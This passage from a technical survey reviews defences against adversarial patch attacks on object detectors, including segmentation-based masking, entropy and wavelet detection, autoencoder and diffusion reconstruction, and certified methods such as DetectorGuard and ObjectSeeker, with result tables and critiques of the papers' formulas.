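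| Pascal VOC | AP | AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, undefended | 49.2 | 76.4 |
| Clean, PatchZero | 48.4 | 75.3 |
| Attacked, undefended | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| PatchZero, non-adaptive attack | 41.5 | 66.1 |
| PatchZero, adaptive attack | 35.1 | 60.0 |

Against a non-adaptive attack, PatchZero came within 1.5 points of the AP that removing the exact patch would give. The adaptive attack lowered its AP by another 6.4 points.

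These patches could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A printed patch has no such limit, so the test doesn't show how well PatchZero would do against one. Xu and colleagues' image classification results on ImageNet suggest that the limit matters. The adaptive attack lowered accuracy from 76.80% to 70.02% with a limit of 0.3, and from 75.60% to 55.46% with no effective limit. The two tests used different optimisers, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

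Another classification test, on aerial photographs, shows how much accuracy depends on finding every patch pixel. When the attack became adaptive, the share of patch pixels that the segmenter found fell only from 99.8% to 98.8%, but accuracy fell from 85.0% to 76.4%. The 98.8% average could conceal a few patches that the segmenter missed entirely, but Xu and colleagues attribute part of the loss to thin strips left at the patch border. Dilation and shape completion both address those strips, but they also remove some of the clean image.

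PatchZero, trained only on square patches, also worked against other shapes. A set of diamond, octagonal and rectangular patches reduced an undefended Faster R-CNN's mAP from 27.33 to zero. With PatchZero, the mAP was 20.67.

The choice of training patches mattered too, and patches that are hard to see seem to make better training material. On ImageNet, a segmenter trained on patches from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which are less conspicuous, did almost as well against conspicuous patches as one trained on them. A segmenter trained on conspicuous patches scored only 67% to 72% against Carlini–Wagner patches, compared with 77.41% for the one trained on Carlini–Wagner patches. NAPGuard similarly gained from training on images where the patch stands out less.

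Xu and colleagues describe three common failures:

- The segmenter misses a patch whose texture resembles the background.
- The mask leaves some adversarial pixels uncovered.
- The patch lies on top of the main object, so even a perfect mask hides what the detector needs.

Better segmentation could fix the first two. The third comes from blanking out the patch, and no improvement in the segmenter will remove it.

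### Learning the mask from the detector's errors

Adversarial Pixel Masking (APM) drops the true mask from training altogether. Chiang and colleagues place a U-Net called MaskNet in front of a pre-trained detector f with weights θ. MaskNet, written g with weights ξ, outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the defence multiplies the image by these numbers. A value of 1 leaves a pixel alone and 0 blanks it out. Training solves

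$$\min_\xi\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p}\ \mathcal L\big(f(x'\odot g(x';\xi);\,\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where x′ is the image x with adversarial patches p pasted in. The inner step searches for patches that cause the largest detection error despite the mask. The outer step changes MaskNet's weights to reduce that error, while the detector's weights stay fixed.

MaskNet learns what to mask from the detector's loss, which rises when a harmful patch is left visible or a real object is masked. It can therefore learn to remove patches and let clean pixels through without being given correct masks. Its output varies smoothly between 0 and 1, so gradients flow through it during training without the approximations that a hard threshold requires. But training on the detector's loss makes MaskNet dependent on one detector and on labelled boxes, so APM lacks the independence that lets SAC's segmenter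 work with several detectors.

Chiang and colleagues trained APM against hiding attacks on YOLOv3. On COCO, each image contained one 80 by 80 patch at a random position. On INRIA, every person had a patch. They also tried letting the detector's weights change during training, and the results differ between the two datasets:

| mAP | Undefended | APM, detector fixed | APM, detector also trained |
|---|---|---|---|
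| COCO, clean | 52.3 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| COCO, 30-step attack | 26.1 | 46.8 | 47.2 |
| INRIA, clean | 87.4 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| INRIA, 30-step attack | 0.5 | 82.0 | 89.4 |

On COCO, APM recovered most of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.3 points, which supports leaving the detector unchanged. On INRIA, which has only 614 training images, the fixed-detector version lost 4.4 points on clean images. Chiang and colleagues attribute this loss to overfitting and use the version with a trainable detector for their main INRIA results. Because those results combine MaskNet with adversarial training of the detector, they can't show how well MaskNet would work in front of an unmodified one.

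The attacker in these tests had the weights of both networks. On INRIA, APM with a trainable detector still scored 88.3 after 100 attack steps, although training had used only 30. A score that stops falling as attack steps increase can indicate either real robustness or an attack that no longer has useful gradients to follow. Chiang and colleagues' masks support real robustness, since they cover the whole patch under both weak and strong attacks.

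Measurements inside the detector also suggest that masking works as intended. On COCO, masking reduced the average distance between the features of attacked and clean images from 1.381 to 0.286. The detector therefore computed features close to those of the clean image, even though part of the picture was missing.

Patches unlike those in training reduced APM's accuracy only moderately. Against 50-step attacks on INRIA, it scored 88.6 with patches like those in training, and between 81.0 and 82.5 when Chiang and colleagues moved the patches, shrank them by half, enlarged them slightly or stretched them to twice the width. A version trained on both noisy and smooth patches scored about 89 against either kind, but its score on clean images was 82.9, almost five points below that of the version trained on noisy patches alone.

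APM worked in most street tests with a printed patch that hid its carrier from YOLOv3, but the paper gives no success rate. In other tests, MaskNet sometimes left part of a patch visible or covered people near the edge of the image. In a few pictures, its mask made the detector report a person who wasn't there. Crowded patches and very small objects also caused failures.

### Replacing the trained segmenter with general-purpose models

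SAC, PatchZero and MaskNet all learn from examples of patches, so they may not protect against new kinds of patch. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* retrained the SAC and PatchZero segmenters on patches for vehicles in a driving simulator. Both removed noisy patches completely but missed a camouflage patch that was a mosaic of colours from the surroundings. Retraining for each new patch takes considerable resources, and several newer defences avoid it by using existing models trained for general tasks.

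*Segment and Recover* (Gu and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) uses FastSAM, a network that divides any image into regions without identifying what they show. Its defence, SAR, must then decide which region is the patch. SAR compresses the image as a JPEG, which removes much of the fine detail, and measures how much each pixel changes. It also measures how strongly each small window of the image resembles its neighbours. It combines the two measures with equal weight into a heat map of suspicious areas, and treats a FastSAM region as a patch if the suspicious area covers a large enough share of it.

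SAR then fills the hole instead of blanking it out. Its inpainting network uses Fourier transforms, which let each filled pixel depend on the entire image. In an ordinary network, a pixel in the middle of a large hole may receive information only from other missing pixels. Inpainting cannot recover what a printed patch concealed, but the detector may still recognise a half-covered car if the missing part is filled in plausibly.

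Gu and Jafarnejadsani report that SAR located 91.47% of DPatch patches on Pascal VOC, compared with 39.60% for PAD, the training-free defence on which they based SAR. SAR located 74.20% of the person-hiding patches of Thys and colleagues. The evidence that SAR protects detectors is harder to interpret because, as with Ad_YOLO+, the "provable" scores are empirical measurements and the "adaptive" patches are not optimised against the defence.

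Recall for an undefended Faster R-CNN rose from 0.53 to 0.61 as the patches grew from 20% to 40% of the object's box, and with SAR it rose from 0.82 to 0.88. Larger patches should normally lower recall more, so these attacks may not have worked as intended. Gu and Jafarnejadsani also report that a translucent patch, made by placing a small dot on the camera lens, gets past SAR.

Jing, Wang and colleagues, in *False Positives Matter* (2026), replace the heat map with a multimodal language model, which takes pictures and text as input. Their defence, SATED, gives the model a written description of adversarial patches as limited in area, intended to mislead a vision system, and different in meaning and style from the surrounding scene. The model lists suspicious regions, then checks whether each one belongs in its surroundings. For the regions it still classifies as patches, it outputs boxes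 and points, which the segmentation network SAM2 uses to produce a precise mask. The model also writes an instruction for an image generator, which repaints the masked area.

The second check is for damage that average precision can fail to reflect. Jing and colleagues show earlier defences blanking out faces and shop windows while the detector still finds every pedestrian. The detection score hardly changes, but the image may be useless for anything else.

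Jing and colleagues tested 11 patches on INRIA with three detectors, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and DETR. Across patches and detectors, mAP ranged from 50.1 to 94.2 without a defense and from 88.1 to 96.7 with SATED. SAC raised Faster R-CNN's mAP from 57.9 to 81.8 against one of these patches but left it at 56.3 against another. SATED's consistency is the best argument so far for using a model with broad knowledge of what belongs in a scene. Jing and colleagues also report that an adaptive attack on SATED had almost no effect.

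*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) focuses on patches that are tiny, irregular or similar to the background. In a heat map of the whole image, the signal from such a patch can disappear among ordinary textures. The paper's defence, APEX, first runs the detector with a very low confidence threshold, such as 0.1 instead of 0.5, and crops the image to each box the detector finds, so that the patch fills more of each crop. APEX then combines two heat maps, one of areas that remain conspicuous after blurring and one of abrupt edges, and matches them with regions from a general segmentation network. An inpainting network repairs the selected areas.

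This approach assumes that a hiding patch pushes an object's confidence below the usual threshold but not below the very low one of 0.1, and that the patch lies on or near the object. The attack of Thys and colleagues does not stop lowering object confidence at 0.1, so an attacker may be able to break the first assumption by optimising for longer. Saha and colleagues' corner patch broke the second by hiding objects elsewhere in the image without touching them.

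## Finding patches by properties that patches share

A segmenter trained on known patches can miss a new one, as the SAC and PatchZero segmenters missed a camouflage patch. Retraining helps only after someone has seen the new attack. A defence can instead look for a property that every effective patch must have. An attacker can make a patch look like noise, a dog or a flower, but the patch always has to change the detector's output from a small area, usually when viewed from many distances and angles. If this requires some measurable property, the defence will find any patch that has it, and an attacker who removes the property to avoid detection will be left with a patch that does little harm.

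The argument holds only if patches need the property to be effective. The property must also be rare in ordinary scenes, or the defence will blank out fences, foliage and printed T-shirts.

### Pixel changes and entropy

Early patches looked like coloured noise, with large jumps in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Naseer, Khan and Porikli used these jumps in local gradients smoothing (LGS), which they introduced in 2019 for image classifiers. Gradient here means the change in brightness from pixel to pixel, not the gradient of a loss. *DetectorGuard* (2021) lists LGS as one of the first two patch defences without a proof of robustness, and describes both as vulnerable to attackers who know about them.

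LGS scales this gradient to lie between 0 and 1 and averages it over overlapping blocks. In blocks with an average below a threshold, it sets the gradient to zero, so those blocks stay as they are. It then darkens the remaining pixels in proportion to their gradient g:

$$x'=x\odot\big(1-\min(1,\lambda g)\big)$$

With λ = 2.3, a common setting, a pixel with a gradient of 0.2 keeps 54% of its value, and any pixel with a gradient above 0.43 turns black.

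In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) put LGS in front of a Faster R-CNN detector and tested it on INRIA photographs. LGS raised mAP from 3.8 to 96.1 against a noisy DPatch patch, but only from 65.2 to 70.4 on average over six naturalistic patches. On YOLOv5s, it lowered mAP from 28.5 to 18.2 against one of the printable patches of Thys and colleagues. Attackers evidently don't need the strong changes between neighbouring pixels that LGS looks for.

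Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, measure how unpredictable an area is. Their defence, also called Jedi, slides a window over the image and computes the Shannon entropy of the pixels inside it:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where p_i is the share of pixels with grey level i. A window with two equally frequent levels has an entropy of 1 bit, because each level contributes ½ × 1. A window with 256 equally frequent levels has an entropy of 8 bits, the maximum for an ordinary greyscale image.

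Tarchoun and colleagues compared pieces of patches with random 50 by 50 pixel crops from photographs. The mean entropy of the patches was at least 30% higher, although the two distributions overlapped slightly. They also found that when an attack optimised a patch from a uniform starting image, the patch's entropy soon rose above the average for natural images and approached that of random noise. They argue that this happens because a universal patch has to pack a lot of information into a small area. In support of this, when they forced a patch for image classifiers to have low entropy, it lost most of its effect.

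However, image regions without a patch can also have high entropy. Entropy depends on how often each grey level occurs, not on where it occurs. A smooth ramp from black to white through all 256 levels therefore has the same 8 bits of entropy as random noise, while a sharp checkerboard of two greys has only 1 bit.

Jedi allows for differences between scenes by setting its threshold for each image:

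$$\text{threshold}=\mu_{clean}+(w_{tolerance}+w_{image})\,\sigma_{clean}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images of the same kind. One weight reflects how cautious the defender wants to be, and the other depends on the entropy of the current image. *Saliuitl* (2025) criticises entropy methods, among others, for relying on a fixed threshold. This criticism does not fully apply to Jedi, because its threshold changes with the image, but its settings still have to suit the scene and the attack. Jing and colleagues found that the default settings worked less well in their tests and retuned them for some patches.

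The areas above the threshold are often only fragments of the patch. Jedi discards scattered fragments, which usually come from edges in the scene, and passes the rest to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Tarchoun and colleagues trained the autoencoder to turn fragments into complete patch shapes, using masks with the likely positions, sizes and shapes of patches, so Jedi does use some prior knowledge about attacks. Finally, Jedi fills the masked area with colours from around it.

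Jedi's results depend heavily on the background. Against the patch of Thys and colleagues, it raised average precision from 39.60 to 88.21 on CASIA, a set of indoor images of people, where the clean score was 91.47. On INRIA's outdoor scenes, it raised average precision only from 12.17 to 28.03, with a clean score of 53.22, probably because streets and trees, like patches, have high entropy. Tarchoun and colleagues write that Jedi accurately locates between 85.3% and 93.5% of patches, but in their own results it located 38.80% of naturalistic patches on INRIA, while LGS located 73.11%.

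*AntiStyler* describes a newer defence that also detects patches by their randomness. It masks pixels whose visual style appears random and cleans up the mask with spatial filters.

### Wavelets for patches and adversarial textures

An attacker who avoids sharp pixel-to-pixel changes may still use strong contrasts between larger blocks of colour. This is especially relevant to adversarial textures, which cover a whole outfit. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a defence called ASD that measures contrast at several scales.

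ASD uses the discrete wavelet transform. It converts the image to greyscale and divides it into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. For a block with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it computes an average-like value A and three details:

$$A=\tfrac12(a+b+c+d),\quad D^h=\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad D^v=\tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad D^d=\tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

In a uniform block, all three details are zero. If the right half is brighter than the left by s, then D^h is s and the other two are zero. The values of A form an image half as wide and half as high, and ASD repeats the calculation on that image to measure coarser patterns.

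At each level, ASD combines the three details into one strength, the square root of the sum of their squares, and averages it over neighbouring blocks. It marks a block as adversarial if this average exceeds 0.17 at the finest level, 0.34 at the next and 0.68 at the third. The threshold doubles at each level because each transform doubles the values of A in a uniform area. The final mask M combines the areas marked at every level.

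ASD both masks and filters. The wavelets only locate the suspicious area, and a Gaussian blur then weakens the pattern inside it:

$$\tilde X=X\odot(1-M)+\mathrm{blur}(X)\odot M$$

Pixels outside the mask don't change, and nothing is blanked out. Earlier frequency-based defences filtered the transformed image and rebuilt the whole picture from the result. Zhang and colleagues argue that such filtering is unlikely to remove patches and textures, because these contain large blocks of colour.

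Too many levels can make the outline of a small person look like an adversarial pattern. ASD therefore runs the detector on the original image and on versions made with one, two and three levels, then merges the boxes. This helps against hiding attacks, because one good version is enough to find a person. But merging removes only duplicate boxes, so a false object that the detector reports in the original image would remain. Zhang and colleagues did not test appearing attacks on detectors.

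ASD alone gave limited protection against textures. Under adaptive attacks, it raised the person AP50 of an ordinary Faster R-CNN from 36.99 to 58.78 for the patch of Thys and colleagues, but only from 0.21 to 15.86 for AdvTexture, a repeating clothing pattern. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining ASD with a detector adversarially trained on faint changes to every pixel. Their headline result comes from this combination, which had an average AP50 of 68.69 over two patch and two texture attacks, compared with 33.43 for the same detector without ASD.

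They combine ASD with the trained detector because, they argue, patterns weak enough to escape ASD must be faint, and the detector can handle faint patterns. They prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the details at level i can't exceed 2^i ε. But the argument requires the converse, that small details imply small pixel changes, which is false. Adding the same large amount to every pixel in an area changes the picture greatly but leaves the details inside that area at zero. The combination may still work well in practice, but the proof does not show that an attacker has to use faint patterns.

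Zhang and colleagues also ran a non-adaptive test on videos of people wearing clothes printed with adversarial patterns. With an ordinary Faster R-CNN, only Jedi did well against both patterns in the table. One of them, AdvCaT, is a camouflage pattern restricted to four colours.

| Person AP50, printed clothes | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.23 | 5.94 |
| LGS | 0.44 | 98.83 |
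| Jedi | 80.36 | 92.85 |
| ASD | 85.94 | 18.95 |

ASD slightly outperformed Jedi on AdvTexture, but both older methods did far better on the camouflage clothes. Methods based on contrast and entropy detect different patterns, even among attacks of the same general type.

### Unusual activity inside the network

A patch has to influence the network's output from a small area, so it may cause unusually strong responses inside the network whatever it looks like. Zmask, which Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for such over-activation. It compares each internal value a with the values that clean images produce, using the z-score

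$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on clean images. A z-score of 5 means that the value is five standard deviations above normal. A single high value may be harmless, so Zmask looks for groups of neighbouring high values in both early and late layers. It combines these into a mask and applies the mask to the input image.

This property is closer to what makes a patch harmful than its colours are, but the defence needs access to the network's internal values and has to suit its architecture. Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFender*, observed the second problem in FNC, a related defence that limits the size of internal features in image classifiers. Under one patch attack, accuracy with FNC was 61.3% on Inception-v3, a convolutional network, but 6.3% on Swin-S, a transformer. They attribute the drop to FNC having been designed for convolutional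 networks.

### PAD and objects from outside the scene

PAD, the defence by Jing and colleagues, relies on two differences they expect between a patch and its surroundings because the patch comes from somewhere else. The surroundings should give little information about the patch's content, which they call semantic independence. The patch's image quality should also differ because another device or program produced it, which they call spatial heterogeneity. Neither property depends on the patch's shape, size or appearance. PAD turns each one into a heat map, and SAR later adopted the same two tests.

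For semantic independence, PAD compares each window of the image with the windows above, below, left and right of it. It measures their mutual information, the amount that knowing one window reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a, b) is the share of positions at which window A has grey level a and window B has grey level b. If A contains two equally frequent levels, the mutual information is 1 bit when B is an exact copy and 0 when the levels in B are unrelated to those in A. Each window's heat value is its average mutual information with its neighbours.

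This formula doesn't fit the explanation. Low mutual information should indicate a patch, but the paper uses the value directly as heat and keeps the hottest areas. PAD may work anyway because small windows distort the measurement. For example, two unrelated windows of 16 by 16 pixels might each contain every grey level exactly once. Each level in one window is then paired with only one level in the other, so the first appears to determine the second, and the formula gives 8 bits instead of 0. Fine noise can therefore score high even when neighbouring windows have nothing in common. If PAD's program follows the printed formula, its first heat map may measure something close to entropy.

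For spatial heterogeneity, PAD uses a technique from the detection of forged photographs. JPEG compression converts an image into frequency coefficients, divides each by a step size and rounds the result. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 4 and decodes to 40. Compressing the image again with the same step leaves 40 unchanged, whereas an area with a different history may change. PAD recompresses the image at several quality settings Q_r and measures the change at each pixel, averaged over the c colour channels:

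$$D(x,y,Q_r)=\frac1c\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big[f(x,y,i)-f_{Q_r}(x,y,i)\big]^2$$

Here, f and f_{Q_r} are the values before and after recompression. Recompression changes an area least when the quality setting is close to the area's existing quality, so a patch and its background respond differently. PAD smooths the map of these changes to reduce the effect of texture.

PAD then turns the two heat maps into a mask:

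1. It scales both maps to run from 0 to 255 and averages them with equal weight.
2. It sets the lowest 80% of values to zero.
3. It removes small isolated spots and fills small holes.
4. It runs the Segment Anything Model, which divides the image into regions as FastSAM does for SAR.
5. It selects every region that has more than half its area in the remaining heat map H_p, and fills these regions with black.

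The rule in the last step uses intersection over area:

$$IoA=\frac{\text{area}(\text{region}\cap H_p)}{\text{area}(\text{region})}>0.5$$

Suppose that 2,600 hot pixels lie on a patch of 4,000 pixels held by a person whose outline covers 10,000. The patch scores 0.65 and the person scores 0.26, so PAD removes only the patch. The heat map therefore only has to cover most of the patch, because Segment Anything supplies the exact edge.

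The second step keeps a fifth of the pixels in every image, even a clean one. When there is no patch, PAD depends on the third step to remove these areas, which works if they are scattered. The second step also limits the size of patch that PAD can find, because a region covering more than about 40% of the image can't have half its area among the hottest 20% of pixels, apart from any small holes that PAD fills in.

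Jing and colleagues tested PAD on INRIA against non-adaptive attacks, using the same settings for all patches. The table gives mAP, averaged over three printable patches by Thys and colleagues and over six naturalistic ones.

| INRIA | Clean | DPatch, 100 by 100 pixels | Printable patches | Naturalistic patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, undefended | 96.1 | 3.8 | 55.9 | 65.2 |
| … with PAD | 96.1 | 96.3 | 87.1 | 83.5 |
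| YOLOv5s, undefended | 95.7 | 37.8 | 38.4 | 34.8 |
| … with PAD | 96.2 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 62.9 |

PAD worked much better than LGS on naturalistic patches, although not on all of them. Against one, it covered at least half the patch in only 31% of cases and raised YOLOv5s's mAP only from 36.0 to 42.0.

Most of this protection may come from recompression. In tests on YOLOv8n with five patches, the recompression map alone came within 2.6 points of the full method each time. But a program pasted these patches into the images, which leaves a difference in image quality that would also reveal a harmless pasted picture. When a camera photographs a printed patch, it records and compresses the patch together with the scene. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens spatial heterogeneity, and they found that semantic independence worked better in physical attacks.

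Results on printed patches are still encouraging. On APRICOT photographs, PAD reduced the attack success rate to 2.27%, close to SAC's 2.17%, although SAC had been trained on other photographs from that dataset. Jing and colleagues also filmed nine printed patches in five places and selected 1,100 images in which the attacks worked relatively well. On these images, PAD outperformed Jedi, while SAC made no visible difference.

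### NutNet learns what clean images look like

A defender can train a network on ordinary images and treat whatever it fails to reproduce as a patch, without having to specify what makes a patch unusual. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* with NutNet, an autoencoder meant to reconstruct clean image blocks accurately and fail on everything else.

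NutNet divides a 416 by 416 pixel image into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 pixels. A patch is a small part of what the autoencoder has to reproduce in a whole image, but it can fill most of a block. Small blocks also need only a small network, and NutNet has about 5,000 parameters, compared with over a million in SAC's segmenter. Training needs no adversarial patches, but the block size does depend on knowledge of them, because Lin and colleagues chose it from a survey of earlier attacks, in which effective patches were usually at least 1/30 of the image's height.

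Training on clean blocks alone would not be enough, because an autoencoder can learn to copy any input, including a patch. Lin and colleagues prevent this with what they call destructive training. They paste random noise t, scaled and stretched into different patterns, onto clean images x. If E is the autoencoder and H(x, t) is the image with noise, training minimises

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(x,E(x)\big)+\big|\mu\big(E(H(x,t))\big)\big|+\mathrm{Dist}\big(\sigma^2(E(H(x,t))),\,1\big)$$

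The first term rewards accurate copies of clean images. The other two push the output for noisy images towards a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes it look like noise instead of a copy. (The printed formula lacks the bars around the mean μ, but Lin and colleagues state that the aim is a mean of zero.)

At inference, NutNet measures the difference between each block and its reconstruction and makes two masks. The coarse mask marks entire blocks with a large average error, and the fine mask marks individual pixels with a large error. NutNet removes only the pixels in both masks. The fine mask follows the patch's edge, and the coarse mask prevents NutNet from removing stray pixels across the image.

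Lin and colleagues tested NutNet with six detectors. Averaged over their tests, it raised AP50 under hiding attacks from 49.3 to 72.6. For appearing attacks, they pasted false stop signs and people into street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. AP50 then measured how well the detector found the fake objects, so lower was better, and NutNet reduced it from 80.1 to 2.0. Strong results against both types of attack are unusual, since most defences covered here mainly address hiding.

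NutNet also worked when the patch was far from the objects it concealed. On COCO, Lee and Kolter's patch, placed in the corner of the image, reduced YOLOv3's mAP from 51.3 to 29.9, and NutNet raised it to 43.8. To find out how much damage remained after removal, Lin and colleagues replaced patches on people with plain grey squares of the same size. At five patch sizes, AP50 with NutNet was within four points of the score with grey squares, so the remaining loss must come mostly from covering part of the person.

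NutNet was less effective against naturalistic patches. On YOLOv2, it raised AP50 from 63.7 to 70.8 in one version of the test, well below the clean score of 84.7. On YOLOv4, where the patch had done little damage, NutNet lowered AP50 from 87.7 to 85.1. This may be partly because the pasted noise teaches the autoencoder to reject noisy patterns more than natural-looking ones. NutNet nevertheless gave the best protection against hiding attacks in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues.

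### DIFFender compares two reconstructions

DIFFender, the defence by Kang and colleagues, uses what a diffusion model has learned about ordinary images. A diffusion model generates images by starting with noise and removing it step by step. An older defence, DiffPure, adds some noise to an attacked image and has a diffusion model remove it, which works against faint changes to every pixel. Kang and colleagues found that DiffPure failed against patches because the patch remained when they added little noise, and the rest of the scene lost its structure when they added a lot.

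However, they found that at a noise level of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model restored the ordinary parts of the picture consistently, but its results inside the patch varied between attempts. Their explanation is that the model has learned the patterns of real images and estimates a patch poorly, either because the patch's pattern is unlike anything in those images or because the patch is out of place.

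DIFFender uses this to locate the patch. It adds noise and reconstructs the image twice, once with a text instruction such as "adversarial" (x_a) and once with no text (x_b). It repeats this three times, averages the differences and applies a threshold:

$$\hat M=\mathrm{Binarize}\Big(\frac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}\big|x_a^i-x_b^i\big|\Big)$$

To save time, DIFFender does each reconstruction in a single step instead of the full series. It smooths and slightly enlarges the mask. The same diffusion model then repaints the masked area using the full series, this time with an instruction such as "clean".

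DIFFender's text instructions can be ordinary words, but Kang and colleagues got better results by replacing each instruction with 16 adjustable vectors. They tuned the vectors on eight attacked images, rewarding an accurate mask, a repainted image close to the original, and similar internal classifier features for the two images. They left the diffusion model unchanged. Tuning therefore requires only a few patches.

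The ImageNet test used only photographs that Inception-v3 classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. An attack based on Brown and colleagues' patch reduced it to 0%. DIFFender raised it to 88.3%, even though the attacker had approximate gradients through the defence. With plain words instead of tuned vectors, DIFFender reached 77.9%. Against LaVAN, an attack not used in the tuning, it raised accuracy from 8.2% to 71.9%. Without further tuning, the same vectors raised face recognition accuracy from 42.8% to 60.7% against realistic stickers, which suggests that harmless-looking patterns are harder for DIFFender too.

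These results are for classification and face recognition, so they don't show how well DIFFender protects an object detector, which must find several objects and draw accurate boxes. In *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024) later adapted DIFFender to infrared images and tested it with one-stage and two-stage detectors. Because infrared images have less texture, the researchers added a special vector to the text instructions and two more losses for heat patterns and edges.

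### ADAV compares frames of a video

In video, a defence can check for sudden changes in the detector's output. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, which is designed for cars. ADAV compares the detector's current output with its output from half a second earlier, since a car ahead should still be in roughly the same place. If the two differ too much, ADAV calculates which pixels contributed most to the difference and replaces the most suspicious areas with a neutral colour.

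Mu added moving patches to 100 driving videos from BDD100K. On the attacked videos, ADAV raised the mAP of YOLOv5s from 0.22 to 0.36, compared with 0.30 for LGS. On clean videos, it lowered the mAP from 0.46 to 0.44. It flagged 95% of frames with patches near full size or larger but only 52% of those with smaller patches. One missed patch can lead to more, because ADAV stores the output of every frame it considers clean and later uses it as the reference. The next comparison may then be between two attacked frames, which could look consistent. Mu's patches appeared suddenly in the middle of a video. A patch on a distant road sign would grow gradually as the car approached, and might never cause a large enough change within half a second.

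## Masking that comes with a proof

A defence that scores well against known attacks, as ADAV does against patches that appear suddenly, may still fail against a better one. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) sought a proof because defences without one are usually vulnerable to an attacker who knows how they work. Chong Xiang, Prateek Mittal and their co-authors have since built a series of defences on the view that a defence should come with a proof of which attacks cannot succeed.

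### What a certificate means

Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, divide a certified defence into two procedures. The inference procedure runs in deployment and produces the predictions. The certification procedure takes a clean test image x, its true labels y and a set R of regions where the attacker may put a patch. It computes a lower bound τ on the quality of the prediction:

$$\rho\big(\mathrm{INFER}(x'),\,y\big)\ \ge\ \tau\quad\text{for every } x'\in S_{x,R}$$

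The set S contains every image that an attacker can make by filling one allowed region of x with any pixels, and ρ measures the quality of the output. The formula does not depend on how the attacker chooses the pixels, so a new attack algorithm cannot lower τ. SAC's covering guarantee is weaker because it holds only if the segmenter makes few mistakes, and an attacker can cause more mistakes than that.

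A certificate covers only patches in R. It also requires the true labels, so researchers use it to score a defence on a test set rather than to check new camera frames. *MRCert* (2026) covers certification after deployment, for images that already contain a patch.

### Limiting how much a patch can corrupt

*PatchGuard* protects image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a common classifier, each feature in the last layer depends on an area of 483 by 483 pixels, so a small patch can influence most of the features. PatchGuard uses networks with much smaller receptive fields. If a patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field is r pixels wide and neighbouring receptive fields are s pixels apart, the patch can corrupt at most this many features in each direction:

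$$\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

With p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, the limit is 8, so the patch can corrupt at most 64 (8 × 8) of the 2,304 features in a 48 by 48 feature map, or 2.8%. To change the result with so few features, the attacker has to give them extreme values, which PatchGuard detects and masks. Less extreme values may escape the mask but have little effect.

### DetectorGuard raises an alarm

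*DetectorGuard* applies this idea to object detection. It runs an ordinary detector beside a classifier with small receptive fields and compares the results:

1. The classifier examines overlapping windows of the image and decides whether each one contains an object or background.
2. DetectorGuard adds up the scores at each position and applies a threshold. This produces an objectness map, which marks where objects seem to be.
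3. Wherever a box from the ordinary detector overlaps marked positions, DetectorGuard treats these as explained and clears them.
4. If a large cluster of marked positions remains, something seems to be there that the detector missed, and DetectorGuard raises an alarm.

If the detector instead reports an object that the map does not show, DetectorGuard uses the detector's output. This keeps accuracy on clean images high, because robust classifiers miss many objects.

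The proof relies on the classifier setting negative evidence to zero when it combines evidence, so an attacker who wants to hide an object can at most reduce the corrupted evidence to zero. For every allowed patch position, the certification procedure makes this worst-case change and rebuilds the map. If a large enough cluster always remains inside the object's true box, no patch within the limits can hide the object without setting off the alarm.

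When DetectorGuard raises an alarm, it returns no boxes instead of restoring the missed one. This is useful only if someone or something else can take over, such as the driver of a partly automated car. The proof doesn't rule out an attacker setting off the alarm on purpose. The guarantee also doesn't cover the object's class, since a box of any class can account for the marked positions.

With YOLOv4 on Pascal VOC, DetectorGuard lowered clean AP50 only from 92.9 to 92.4 and raised false alarms on 4.0% of clean images. But for a 32×32-pixel patch in a 416×416 image, its certified recall, the share of all true objects that have a certificate, was 24.6% when the patch was far from the object, 18.6% when it was close and 7.5% when it was on the object.

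### ObjectSeeker masks half the image at a time

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) does without the special classifier and the alarm. It draws k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal lines across the image and, for each line, makes two copies of the image, one with each side masked. It then runs an ordinary detector on the 4k masked copies and the original. With the default k = 30, this takes 121 detector runs per image.

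If a line does not cross the patch, the whole patch lies on one side of it, and the copy with that side masked contains no adversarial pixels. ObjectSeeker doesn't have to identify this copy or the patch's size or location. A line that misses the patch does not always exist, although Xiang and colleagues state that one does for a patch of any shape. A thin diagonal strip from corner to corner covers few pixels but crosses every line, so no copy removes it completely.

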